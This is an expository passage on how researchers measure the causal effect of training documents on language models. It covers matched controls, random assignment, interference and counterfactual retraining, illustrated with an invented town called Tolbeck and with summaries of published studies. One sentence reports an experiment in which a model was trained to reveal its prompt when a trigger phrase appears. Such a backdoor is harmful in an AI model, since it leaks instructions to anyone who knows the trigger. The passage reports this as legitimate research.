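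Overlap between test questions and training data can matter even when it is rare. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares models trained on text chosen by a filter with models trained on random text. The researchers searched for test questions that shared a 13-word sequence with the training corpus. Dropping those questions from the test barely changed the filter's advantage. When they removed the overlap from the training data instead, the advantage fell by about a sixth, from 4.13 to 3.40 percentage points, but the filter still improved results.

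### Checking balance

The standardised mean difference expresses the gap between two groups in units of their typical spread:

SMD = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / √((s₁² + s₀²) / 2)

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the averages of some property in the tested group and the control group, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations. Suppose the Tolbeck documents mention the town hall 2.4 times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and a first draft of the control mentions it 1.5 times, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Dividing the difference of 0.9 by the typical spread of about 1.10 gives an SMD of 0.81. A common rule of thumb accepts absolute values below 0.1, so this draft fails badly, because removing the stone also removed much of the text about the town hall.

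Two random sets of 50 documents from the same source will have an SMD above 0.1 on any given property about 60% of the time, because the standard error is about √(2/50) = 0.2. Small groups therefore need deliberate matching even if both come from the same source.

A significance test is a poor substitute for the standardized mean difference (SMD), because small groups can differ a lot without the difference being significant. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared two groups of 20 verbs matched on five properties, including frequency and concreteness, and reported no significant differences, with every p-value above 0.20. In an ordinary t-test with 20 items per group, an SMD of 0.4 would still give a p-value above 0.20. The groups may have been much closer than that, but the p-values alone can't show it.

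The SMD covers only the properties that the experimenter thought to measure. A broader check is to hide the tested statement in every document and train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the groups are well matched, the classifier should do little better than guessing on new documents.

### A control for Tolbeck

No web page resembles a document about an invented town, so the experimenter has to write the controls. The easiest way is to write the documents in pairs, with each pair following one outline, such as a guidebook entry covering the river, the market and the town hall. The tested version might include the sentence "The town hall, built of granite, faces the market square", and the control "The town hall, long and low, faces the market square".

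Each control must have as many tokens as its partner, about 300, for a total of 15,000 across all controls. It goes into the same slot in the training data, so all the other text stays where it was. The controls name Tolbeck and its town hall as often as the originals do, but they mention no building stone, quarry or mason. They keep the originals' other facts, including any statement that the market is on Thursdays.

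The market day then serves as a check, because both models should be about equally likely to answer "Thursday" when asked about it. If only the model trained on the originals gives that answer, the two groups of documents differ in more than granite, or noise between training runs is large.

FakeWiki's answer-free documents could serve as controls of this kind, though some of them state a changed fact instead of leaving it out.

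### When the match is too close

If a control is matched so closely that it still contains part of what causes the behaviour, the measured effect will be too small. This problem is known as over-matching.

An embedding search could easily cause this in the Tolbeck example. The closest neighbours of the Tolbeck documents are those about the other 39 towns, all of which say that the town hall is built of granite. If the experimenter models the controls on these and writes about a 41st town with a granite hall, the controls strengthen the general pattern, and the model might give granite a probability of 0.60 for Tolbeck. The probability with the original documents is 0.90, so the effect would appear to be 0.30. The paired controls, which name no stone, leave the probability at 0.40 and give an effect of 0.50.

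Screening for the word "granite" would catch this mistake but could miss subtler ones, such as a control that mentions a geology museum or describes the hall as grey and speckled. The cause of a behaviour is often spread over many features of a text. If the tested dialogues teach an assistant to be rude, controls that remove only the insults and keep the tone may still teach some of the rudeness.

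An experimenter can check for over-matching by comparing a close control with a distant one. In a supplementary experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced documents that mentioned both halves of a fact with documents that expressed the same kind of relation between different names, such as another country and its capital. Replacing the original documents with random ones had a similar effect. Texts about other capitals therefore seem to have done little to teach the model a given capital, and either control would have worked. If the distant control had given a much larger effect, the experimenter would still have had to work out whether the close control also helped teach the fact or the distant one differed in some irrelevant way.

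### Traces of machine-written text

Language models often write the planted documents, as in CATT and FakeWiki. If the controls are ordinary web pages, the two groups differ in authorship as well as content. Machine-written text tends to use certain words unusually often, with regular sentence lengths and tidy structure, and is usually easy for other language models to predict. A model trained on it may pick up the style, which can be mistaken for a change in behaviour, especially if the test scores long answers.

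To fix this, the same language model should write both versions from the same outline, with the same instructions and settings apart from the tested fact. If a screen then discards every control that mentions stone, the remaining controls may be shorter or contain less about buildings. Discarding both members of a pair whenever either fails the screen keeps the groups comparable.

Wang and Kanamori's second set of pools shows how much one-sided editing could distort a comparison, although a program substituted names in these pools rather than a language model rewriting the text. They wanted to know whether it matters if web text uses the same names for people and places as the target dataset. In one pool, the program replaced each relevant name with the target's preferred form. In the other, it used a different alias for the same person or place, so both pools went through the same kind of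 edit.

The pool with the preferred names had a gradient alignment of 0.335 with the target, and the pool with the other aliases had 0.393, a difference of 0.058. The source documents had an alignment of 0.232 before any substitution. Comparing the preferred names with this unedited text would have given a difference of 0.103 in the opposite direction. Other processing may account for part of the gap between edited and unedited text, but it would still have distorted the comparison.

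### The control defines the question

A group effect compares one set of documents with another, so its size depends on the control. Replacing granite with basalt in all 50 Tolbeck documents gives a valid control, matched in length, topic, style and every other fact. The model might then give granite a probability of 0.05, for an effect of 0.85, compared with an effect of 0.50 using the controls that name no stone. Both effects are correct. The 0.50 is the effect of stating granite instead of leaving the stone out. The 0.85 is the effect of stating granite instead of basalt, and it is larger because the basalt documents lower the probability of granite.

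Random web pages would be a third valid control, for measuring the effect of the Tolbeck documents as a whole. The probability of "granite" might fall to 0.40 again, but the model could no longer give the market day.

Misra and Mahowald's experiment allows a similar comparison with real models. Removing all the "a beautiful five days" phrases lowered accuracy from about 70% to 47%, while replacing them with "five beautiful a days" lowered it to about 43%. With three seeds per condition, the 4-point difference may be noise, but one would expect a larger drop if the scrambled phrases taught the models a competing word order.

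The best control depends on the decision the experiment is meant to inform. A developer who plans to replace a group of documents with ordinary web text should use such text as the control. One who plans to correct an error in the documents should use the corrected versions. The experimenter should choose the control before training and report it with the effect, because trying several and reporting only the largest effect would overstate the result.

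## What does random assignment of documents add?

Random assignment makes two sets of documents alike, on average, in all properties, including those that the experimenter did not measure and so could not match.

Each Tolbeck document and its control differ only in what they say about the stone, but one training run can include only one version of each town's documents. An experimenter who trains a single model therefore has to compare towns that got the granite documents with towns that didn't, and those towns may differ in ways that nobody measured. For instance, some of the invented names may sound like real quarry towns, and someone choosing the towns by hand could easily put more of these names in the granite group without noticing. A random shuffle doesn't depend on the names, so it can't favour them.

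A single random split can still be uneven by chance. If 10 of the 40 names sound like quarry towns, each half gets five on average, but about 27% of splits are at least as uneven as 7 to 3. Lopsided splits become rarer with more towns, and the standard error allows for the imbalance that remains. The experimenter can also pair towns that are similar on measurable traits, then flip a coin to assign the two towns in each pair.

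### Forty towns in one run

In a within-run design, the experimenter shuffles the 40 towns, then plants canary groups for 20 of them and matched controls for the other 20. After training one model, they ask it about each town hall 100 times and record the share of "granite" answers. If the share averages 70% for the canary towns and 10% for the control towns, the estimated effect is 60 percentage points.

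If the standard deviation between towns within the two groups is 0.3, the standard error is

SE = √(0.3²/20 + 0.3²/20) ≈ 0.095

and a 95% interval runs from about 0.41 to 0.79. The 20 in this formula is the number of towns, because the experimenter assigned towns and not answers. Treating the 2,000 answers in each group as independent would give a standard error of about 0.012, which is far too small. Asking more questions about the same towns would hardly narrow the interval, whereas using 160 towns would halve it.

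The 0.60 is an average over towns. The experimenter can't use it to find the effect for Tolbeck alone, because they never observe Tolbeck both with and without its granite documents. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a limitation of comparing documents within one run.

### The permutation test

If the documents had no effect on any town, the answers about each town would have been the same whichever group it was in. The experimenter can therefore keep the 40 results, shuffle the labels "canary" and "control" among them many times, and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least 0.60.

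With four towns, there are only six ways to choose two for the canary group, so the p-value could never be lower than 1/6. With 40 towns there are about 138 billion ways, and the experimenter tries a random sample of, say, 10,000. The p-value is

p = (1 + shuffles with a difference at least as large) / (1 + all shuffles tried)

In this example, the shuffled differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.13. A difference of 0.60 is more than four times that, so probably none of the 10,000 shuffles would reach it, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

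The test doesn't assume that the results follow a bell curve, which is useful because shares of answers often pile up near 0 and 1. It does require that the experimenter assigned the towns at random. It also accounts only for chance in the assignment within this one run. A run with another seed might give a different effect, and a single run can't show how much the effect varies.

### The same groups across many runs

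In an across-run design, the experimenter trains many models and flips a new coin for every town in every run. With 16 runs, about eight will include Tolbeck's canary group and the rest will include its control. Tolbeck's effect is its average share of "granite" answers in the runs with the canary group minus the average in the runs with the control. The same 16 runs also give an effect for each of the other 39 towns, because each town has its own coin flips. Testing the towns one at a time with 16 runs each would take 640 runs.

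The coin flips for different towns are independent, so on average half of the other towns have granite documents whether or not Tolbeck does. The other towns make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Datamodels use random subsets of the training data in much the same way, though without matched controls.

| | Within one run | Across many runs |
|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter compares | Different towns in the same model | The same town in different models |
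| Effect estimated | Average over towns, for one model | One effect per town, averaged over models |
| Variation between seeds | Unknown | Included in the standard error |

How many runs an across-run design needs depends on how much the answers vary from run to run. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, object that averaging over runs measures memorisation for an architecture, not for any specific model. Someone auditing a released model wants to know the documents' effect on that model, which may differ quite a bit from the average over 16 similar ones.

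### Coin flips in a real training run

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) combined matching with random assignment in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its training with some of the text replaced. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, on source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict beforehand. A coin flip decided which document of each pair went into the training data. The model from the institute's own run served as the comparison because that run used the same seed and otherwise the same text.

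They defined a document's gain as its average log-probability per token in the new model minus the same average in the comparison model. The effect of training on a document is then

effect = average of [gain(inserted document) − gain(held-out partner)]

For the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents in which they inserted one document a single time, the average effect was 0.0221, which makes each token about 2% more likely. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of the pairs. Their permutation test swapped the labels within pairs, because each coin flip was equally likely to have chosen the other document. The observed average was 40 standard deviations from the average expected under these swaps.

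Banaei and colleagues also found that this effect, though clear on average, is hard to detect in a single document. With 13 matched pairs, a researcher would have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect at the 5% level. But the same log-probability comparison identified only 3.8% of individual inserted documents at a 1% false-alarm rate. A within-run experiment is therefore a much better check on an attribution method's scores for groups of documents than on its score for any one document.

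### When one group affects another

We can read the 0.60 as the effect of a town's own documents only if those documents don't change the model's answers about other towns. Statisticians call this assumption no interference. It is reasonable in many drug trials, because one patient's pill doesn't treat another patient. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) gives vaccine trials as a case where it fails, because herd immunity also protects people who didn't get the vaccine. Language models are closer to the vaccine case, since every document changes the same parameters. König and colleagues write that researchers have discussed interference much less than systematic differences between the groups.

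The 20 canary groups might teach the model that town halls in texts of this kind are granite. Suppose it would have answered "granite" only 2% of the time if no town had granite documents. The 10% for the control towns then includes 8 percentage points of spillover, and planting the canary groups has a full effect of 0.68 on the canary towns, not 0.60. Interference can also exaggerate an effect. If the model instead learned that a hall with no stated stone is probably wooden, it would answer "granite" for the control towns less than 2% of the time.

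Training many models doesn't remove interference, because a group's effect can depend on which other groups are present. When all 39 other towns had granite documents, Tolbeck's own documents raised the probability of "granite" from 0.40 to 0.90, an effect of 0.50. If only about half of the towns had granite documents, the effect could well be 0.60. But an across-run design lets the experimenter measure the interference by checking whether the models' answers about Tolbeck change with the documents planted for the other towns.

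The permutation test is still valid with interference, but only as a test of whether the assignment changed any result. It can't separate a town's own effect from spillover.

Banaei and colleagues could measure spillover because they had a comparison model trained without the inserted documents. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 even though neither model had trained on them. ArXiv papers inserted once gained only 0.0232 more. ArXiv papers supplied 60.8 million of the 67.3 million inserted tokens, so the new model had probably become better at predicting such papers in general. Differences between seeds can't explain the gain, because two official runs with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average on documents that neither had trained on.

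Comparing the two models on the inserted arXiv papers alone would show a gain of roughly 0.065, but only part of it comes from training on those exact papers. Comparing each paper with its held-out partner removes most of the spillover, because both come from the same source, but some remains because the spillover varied a lot from document to document.

### Ten experiments in one run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) tested whether researchers can run several experiments in a single training run. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with ten experiments in the same data, and repeated this with three other models, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. The experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. In one they planted facts about fictional entities, in another they planted test questions, and in a third they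 trained the model to reveal its prompt when the input contained a trigger phrase.

Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced their main findings. The experiments hardly changed the model's general ability. On 10,000 test questions that weren't part of the experiments, it got 55.15% right, compared with 55.51% for a model trained without them.

These replications are only indirect evidence that the experiments didn't interfere. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same probability distribution whichever of the others are in the run. Checking this directly for ten experiments would mean training models on up to 1,024 combinations, so they developed a cheaper test:

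1. Take a checkpoint from partway through training.
2. Train it for a few more steps, with about 1% of the data coming from one experiment.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments.
4. Repeat this for each experiment, starting from the same checkpoint, and once with all of them together.

Two experiments interfere if training on the data for one changes the outcome of the other. The researchers first checked that their test for interference worked by trying it on standard exams they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own experiments, though the test wasn't suitable for the one on verbatim memorisation.

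This is encouraging, but a few steps of concentrated training could miss effects that build up over a whole run. The experiments were also very different from one another, and Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that experiments on similar behaviours may well interfere. Hubble gives this warning some support. Wei and colleagues found little interference between different kinds of planted text but some among the WinoGrande puzzles. The 40 towns are about as similar as groups can be, so an experimenter shouldn't assume they are independent. The experimenter could run the same test here by briefly training a checkpoint on the granite documents for 20 towns and checking whether "granite" becomes more likely for the other 20.

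### Random splits that already exist

Sometimes a developer has already assigned documents at random for another purpose. The Pile, a corpus of 22 datasets, is randomly split into training and test documents. Its builders upweighted the datasets they considered better by repeating them, so a Wikipedia article could appear up to three times in training, or not at all if it was in the test set. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used this split in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* to study whether upweighting makes a model memorise documents, a question that matters in copyright cases.

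They took up to 1,000 training documents and 1,000 test documents from each dataset. They then calculated the average loss of Pythia 6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, on the 20% of tokens it found hardest in each document's opening. For each dataset they fitted

Y = α + β·D + ε

where Y is a document's loss, D is 1 for training documents and 0 for test documents, and ε is everything else that affects the loss. Because the split is random, β estimates the effect of having the document in training. For Wikipedia, β was −0.024, with a 95% interval from −0.144 to 0.095. The interval included zero for 19 of the 22 datasets, and Wei, Wang and colleagues concluded that upweighting a document has little effect on how well the model memorises it.

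That is fair for large effects, except in the Enron emails, where β was −0.449 and the interval was far from zero. But most of the intervals are too wide to rule out an effect as small as the 0.022 in OLMo 2. The split also compares documents that are in the training data with ones that aren't, so it can't separate the effect of a document's first copy from that of the extra copies.

Wei, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that spillover violates the no-interference assumption, but argue that the assumption is a reasonable approximation because one document usually has a small effect. Many documents together may have a larger effect. For example, a Wikipedia article in the test set may be easier to predict because of all the other Wikipedia articles in training, but the split can't measure how large that benefit is. To estimate the effect of removing a whole dataset, the researchers instead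 used a correlation between a dataset's loss and the number of similar passages in the corpus. It predicted the most noticeable changes for court opinions and biomedical papers. Because the similar passages weren't assigned at random, they treat this prediction as a guide to which retraining experiments to run.

Before this, Lesci and colleagues had studied memorisation in the Pythia models with a method that doesn't need a perfectly random split. They defined memorisation as a text's log-probability after training on it minus what it would have been otherwise. With a random split, texts held out of training can stand in for the missing comparison. But the two sets may differ, for instance if developers remove duplicates only from the training set. Lesci and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

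effect = (trained after − trained before) − (held-out after − held-out before)

Suppose the average log-probability per token rises from −3.10 to −2.98 for the trained texts and from −3.00 to −2.95 for the held-out ones. Comparing only the final values gives −0.03, which would suggest that training on the texts did harm. Subtracting the held-out texts' change of 0.05 from the trained texts' change of 0.12 gives an estimated effect of 0.07. This estimate assumes that both sets would have improved equally if the model hadn't trained on either. That is a weaker assumption than random assignment, but the experimenter can't fully check it. The estimate also misses any spillover that helps both sets.

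Measured with this method, memorisation was stronger and lasted longer in larger Pythia models. It also depended on the learning rate and on a text's position in the training data. Results from smaller models predicted memorisation in larger ones.

### Choosing the content at random

An experimenter can also pick a canary's text at random from a set of alternatives, as with the four-digit codes, and then rank it against the others. This test's false-alarm rate is known only if nothing else in the training data depends on which alternative the experimenter picked.

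Zhang and colleagues argue that naturally occurring text can't support such a test. Articles published after the model's training data was collected are a poor comparison, because they cover newer events and may differ in topic and style. An author's unpublished drafts are closer, but the final version is usually more polished, so a model might assign it a higher probability even without having trained on it.

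Even a perfectly random choice between drafts could fail to show whether a model trained on the published one, because publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia has articles about Harry Potter. A fair comparison would require replacing the name everywhere it had spread and retraining the model. A random number hidden in a web page's code largely avoids this problem, because people are unlikely to read or quote it.

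The same idea would improve the Tolbeck experiment. The experimenter could draw each canary town's material independently from a list of 20, instead of stating granite for every town, and rank it against the other 19 after training. If the model had learned nothing about individual towns, the assigned material would rank first for about two of 40 towns by chance. A general tendency to answer "granite" wouldn't raise that expected number, because each town's material is equally likely to be any of the 20.

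## How is counterfactual retraining carried out, and how much noise must it overcome?

Random assignment within one run gives an average effect over many towns. Measuring the effect of Tolbeck's own 50 documents requires at least two training runs, one with those documents and one with their matched controls. Both runs can start from random weights, from a checkpoint saved partway through training, or from a finished model. A later start takes less compute, but it shows only the effect of adding the documents from that point on.

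### Where to start

For a model of a given size, the compute for a run is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. The table shows how many tokens each option would need in the Tolbeck example.

| Starting point | Tokens per run | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1 billion | How would the model behave if the documents had never been in its training data? |
| Checkpoint nine tenths of the way through | 100 million | What did the documents in the last tenth add to everything before them? |
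| Finished model, fine-tuned once on the 2,000 town documents | 600,000 | What do the documents teach a model that has already finished pretraining? |

For the price of one run from scratch, the experimenter can replay the last tenth ten times or fine-tune about 1,700 times.

But replaying can miss most of the effect. If the 50 documents are spread evenly over the corpus, the last tenth contains about five of them. Replacing those five compares a model trained on 50 Tolbeck documents with one trained on 45, and their answers would hardly differ. To capture the whole effect, the replay has to begin before the first Tolbeck document, probably near the start of training. An experimenter who has only enough compute for a replay could plant all the canaries in the replayed stretch, but models retain late text differently from text spread over the whole run.

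Fine-tuning can't remove anything the model learned in pretraining. The tested documents also make up a much larger share of the data than they would in pretraining, and the learning rate is usually different. A dose that teaches a fact in fine-tuning may therefore be too small in pretraining.

### What to hold fixed

Apart from the tested documents, the two runs should have the same:

- **Starting weights.** Two models with different random weights behave differently even after training on identical data.
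- **Optimiser state.** Common optimisers keep running averages of past gradients for every parameter and use them to set the next step. A checkpoint that stores only the weights loses these averages, so the first steps of the replay would differ from the original ones.
- **Data order.** Every other document should appear at the same step and in the same place in its sequence.
- **Learning-rate schedule.** A replay should continue at the rate the original run had reached, without a new warm-up.
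- **Token count.** If one run is longer, its extra training can look like an effect of the documents.

Batch size, numerical precision, software and, if possible, hardware should match too. Even then, the experimenter should replay the original data as well as the changed data, because a replay doesn't always reproduce the original model.

### Replaying part of OLMo 2's training

Nadkarni and colleagues ran this kind of replay on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, whose developers have published the data and intermediate checkpoints. For their study of facts, they used ParaRel, a set of simple relations such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The procedure for suppressing a fact was as follows:

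1. Find the facts that the model learned at a particular checkpoint. It had to get a fact right there for the first time and keep getting it right until a later checkpoint (step 10,000 for the smaller model and 30,000 for the larger).
2. In the data just before that checkpoint, find the documents that mention both names in any of these facts, such as Greece and Athens.
3. Replace them with unrelated documents from the next stretch of training data. More than 96% of the replacements had exactly as many tokens as the originals.
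4. Go back to the checkpoint before the changed data and train again with the original optimiser state and learning-rate schedule.
5. Test the new model on the chosen facts, and on all the other facts as a control.

The replays covered 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger, all within the first 3,150 steps of training. In a more drastic version, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced every document that mentioned either name. In the reverse experiment, they moved documents that mentioned both names from the next stretch of training into the current one to see whether the model would learn the facts earlier. They trained five times for each condition.

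| Change to the data | Share of documents replaced | Accuracy on the chosen facts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed documents with both names | 0.5–4.7% | Fell, but stayed 30.7–66.5 points above the baseline |
| Removed documents with either name | 17.3–43.7% | Fell far enough to suppress learning completely |
| Added documents with both names | 1.3–9.9% | Rose well above the baseline, but not to 100% |

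The baseline always gives the most common answer for each relation. Accuracy on the control facts barely changed, which is good evidence that the replacements didn't just make the model worse overall. But at such an early stage, the model may already have been getting many of those facts wrong, which would leave less room for a drop.

Documents that mention both names therefore help a model learn a fact, but they can't fully explain how it learned it. The model may have picked up part of the fact from earlier data, or pieced it together from several documents that each mention only one name. The matching was also imprecise. In a sample of matched documents from the fact and exam experiments, GPT-5 judged that between 9.8% and 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and matching method.

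The second study tested gender bias with WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model has to say which profession the pronoun refers to. Nadkarni and colleagues picked pairs that the model got right only when the pronoun fitted the stereotype. In documents that mentioned those professions, they switched the stereotypical pronouns to the other gender, which changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens. The accuracy gap between sentences that fitted the stereotype and those that did not shrank in both models, for stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions alike, and more so in the smaller model. The test sets had only 18 to 91 pairs, and each condition had three runs.

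For the third study, they used exam questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ, which often have no pair of names to search for. For each question, they replaced the 1,000 documents ranked highest by either BM25 or DPR, which compares embeddings. These made up between 3.5% and 21.3% of the documents. The table shows the average and standard deviation, over three runs, of accuracy on questions the model had just learned.

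| Model | Questions | Original data | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU | 89.8 ± 0.8 | 76.0 ± 0.6 | 86.0 ± 2.8 |
| 1B | OpenBookQA | 88.7 ± 2.0 | 70.2 ± 3.0 | 78.0 ± 2.0 |
| 1B | SciQ | 89.8 ± 1.4 | 48.3 ± 2.3 | 59.4 ± 5.7 |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8 ± 3.7 | 46.8 ± 2.1 | 57.1 ± 6.5 |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0 ± 4.9 | 65.3 ± 4.1 | 70.0 ± 1.6 |
| 7B | SciQ | 80.6 ± 2.5 | 50.6 ± 2.4 | 55.0 ± 1.6 |

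Replacing BM25's documents did more harm than replacing DPR's in all six cases. This may be partly because BM25 picked longer documents. For SciQ and the smaller model, BM25's documents made up 18.9% of the tokens, compared with 10.3% for DPR's. A fair comparison would replace the same number of tokens for each method, not the same number of documents.

### The same data can give a different model

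The "original data" column matters most for anyone planning a retraining experiment. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting state, with the same data in the same order. After this replay, the model correctly answered only 78.0–89.8% of the questions it had got right the first time, and 11.9–21.3% of those it had not yet learned.

Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences to splitting the training across many GPUs. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. If a computer rounded to whole numbers, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, but adding the two 0.4s first would give 1, for a total of 101. When many GPUs add up a gradient, the order can vary between runs. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each training step builds on the last.

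Choosing the questions by one run's answers makes the problem worse, because some of those answers were right by luck. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter model trained on changed data with the original checkpoint would have made it appear that replacing DPR's documents lowered OpenBookQA accuracy by 30 points, from 100% to 70%. Comparing it with fresh replays of the original data gives a drop of 8 points. DATE-LM's removal test has the same weakness.

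In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) had already found a similar problem in much smaller models. They trained image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, removed one training image at a time, retrained repeatedly, and tested whether the average effect on each test image differed from zero. When each run started from new random weights, the p-value averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. When the starting weights stayed the same and only the data order varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. In a valid test on pure noise, the p-value would average 0.5.

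Most of the noise for the digits therefore came from the starting weights. The effects also became harder to detect in more complex models. With the starting weights fixed, the average p-value for the digits rose from 0.025 in a two-layer network to 0.786 in a vision transformer. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an attribution score should be trusted only where the true effect is large compared with the noise, which they found for only a few pairs of training and test images. This is another reason to test groups of documents, whose combined effect is more likely to exceed the noise.

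### Changing one row in one batch

Researchers can remove the hardware noise, at least in small models. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained 32 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 2.5 billion tokens, using four versions of the data for each of eight seeds. The four models for each seed had bit-for-bit identical weights until step 200 of 9,536. At that step, three got a different text in one of the batch's 256 rows, and the fourth, called the twin, kept the original row.

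The new row contained a 194-token passage inside a fixed context. One version of the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, who briefly stood in for Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer. Another was about Gizmo Harrington, an invented Beatles pianist, and the third was random characters. The two prose passages changed the batch's gradient by almost the same amount.

Fifty steps later, the models still predicted the passage they had seen slightly better than models trained on the other passage did. For the invented passage, the models trained on it had a loss 0.039 lower than those trained on the Nicol passage, which makes each token about 4% more likely. For the Nicol passage, the advantage was 0.044. Both differences had the same sign for all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither effect was detectable, with estimates of 0.0095 (p = 0.25) for the invented passage and −0.0093 (p = 0.71) for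 the Nicol passage.

To judge whether these effects really faded, we need the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the experiment would detect 80% of the time. At the final step, this was 0.025 for the invented passage, so the experiment would very probably have detected an effect that had stayed at 0.039. For the Nicol passage it was 0.079, nearly twice the early effect, so that effect could have lasted to the end undetected. Speck and Shepard hadn't planned these passage measurements in advance, and they tested only one passage of each kind.

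The result is still a reason for caution about short replays like the ones on OLMo 2, because a model may learn a fact by the end of a 150-step window and forget it by the end of training. Hundreds of documents should have a longer-lasting effect than a single passage, but the experimenter would have to continue the replay to check.

Models that shared a seed still drifted apart. Ten steps after the change, a changed model's training loss differed from its twin's by only about 0.00007, but around step 300 the gap had reached 0.01 or more. By the end of training, the distance between their weights was 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights about as far as prose did, so this distance is a poor measure of what the model learned from the row.

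The models' behaviour differed much less than their weights. To compare two models, Speck and Shepard blended their weights in different proportions and measured how far the blend's loss rose above a straight line between the two models' losses. They had chosen this rise in advance as their main measure. It was 4.93 for models with different seeds and 0.15 for a changed model and its twin. The difference between the two prose passages was 0.0068, well below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032.

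The comparison run needs a matched control rather than the untouched original because any change to the row caused some drift in the model's predictions. At the final step, the largest difference between changed models and their twins in predicting a passage was 0.052, for a passage the changed models had never seen. Comparing the two prose versions with each other cancels the drift they share.

### How many runs are enough?

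Suppose that models trained on the same data differ by a standard deviation of 4 percentage points in how often they answer "granite", and the experimenter wants to detect an effect of 5 points. In the usual approximation, the number of runs per arm (with the documents or with the controls) is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the effect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detection, known as 80% power. With σ = 4 and δ = 5, n is about 10, for a total of 20 runs. Halving the effect to 2.5 points would quadruple the number.

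Pairing can reduce it. The experimenter trains both arms with the same seed and analyses the difference within each pair. If ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair, the standard deviation of the difference is

σ_d = σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

and the number of pairs is (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ_d² / δ². With a correlation of 0.5, σ_d is 4 points and the formula asks for only about five pairs. With a correlation of 0.8, it asks for two.

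Two pairs would be far too few, because the formula treats the standard deviation as known. The experimenter has to estimate it from the same few runs, and an estimate that is too small makes noise look like an effect. A t-test allows for this by raising the required ratio of the effect to its standard error from 1.96 to 2.10 with ten runs per arm, 2.78 with five pairs and 12.7 with two pairs.

| Design | Total runs by the formula | Actual power of that many runs | Total runs needed for 80% power |
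|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 20 | 75% | 24 |
| Paired, correlation 0 | 20 | 70% | 26 |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 10 | 56% | 16 |
| Paired, correlation 0.8 | 4 | 17% | 10 |

If the correlation is zero, pairing increases the number of runs needed by two, because the t-test has fewer independent values for estimating the standard deviation. The correlation was close to zero on Speck and Shepard's main measure, where the standard deviations for the two prose passages were 0.0161 and 0.0236. Independent results would give differences with a standard deviation of 0.0286, and the observed value was 0.0277, which implies a correlation of only about 0.06. However, they had already measured each model against its twin, which may have removed much of the seed's effect. Nguyen and colleagues greatly reduced noise by fixing the starting weights, which suggests that pairing can help with other measures.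 It makes sense to run a few pilot pairs before counting on a high correlation.

The t correction also changes which exam results count as significant. For the 7-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA, replacing DPR's documents lowered accuracy by 8.0 points, with a standard error of about 3.0. That drop is 2.7 times its standard error, which is above the uncorrected threshold of 1.96 but just below the 2.78 required with three runs per arm. The smaller model's 3.8-point drop on MMLU is 2.3 times its standard error, so it also falls short. The 41.5-point drop on SciQ is about 27 times its standard error, so three runs were more than enough to detect it.

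A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. If the estimate is 2 points, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1 to 13 points. The repeated runs on OLMo 2 all started from the same checkpoint and used the same data order, so their spread covers only the noise that arose after that checkpoint. Models trained from different starting weights would probably vary more.

Adding seeds also can't show whether a result would hold for other documents. Speck and Shepard's 32 runs took 9.8 hours each, or about 315 hours in total, and tested only one pair of prose passages. Because pairing by seed had helped so little, they conclude that they would use the same compute to test more pairs of passages. In the Tolbeck example, randomly assigning 40 towns in every run provides this variety without extra compute.

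### Do small models predict large ones?

Few experimenters can afford 24 full training runs of a large model, so they often retrain small ones and hope the results carry over. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested this by training models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and the other four from methods that select useful training text. For each test set, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest model.

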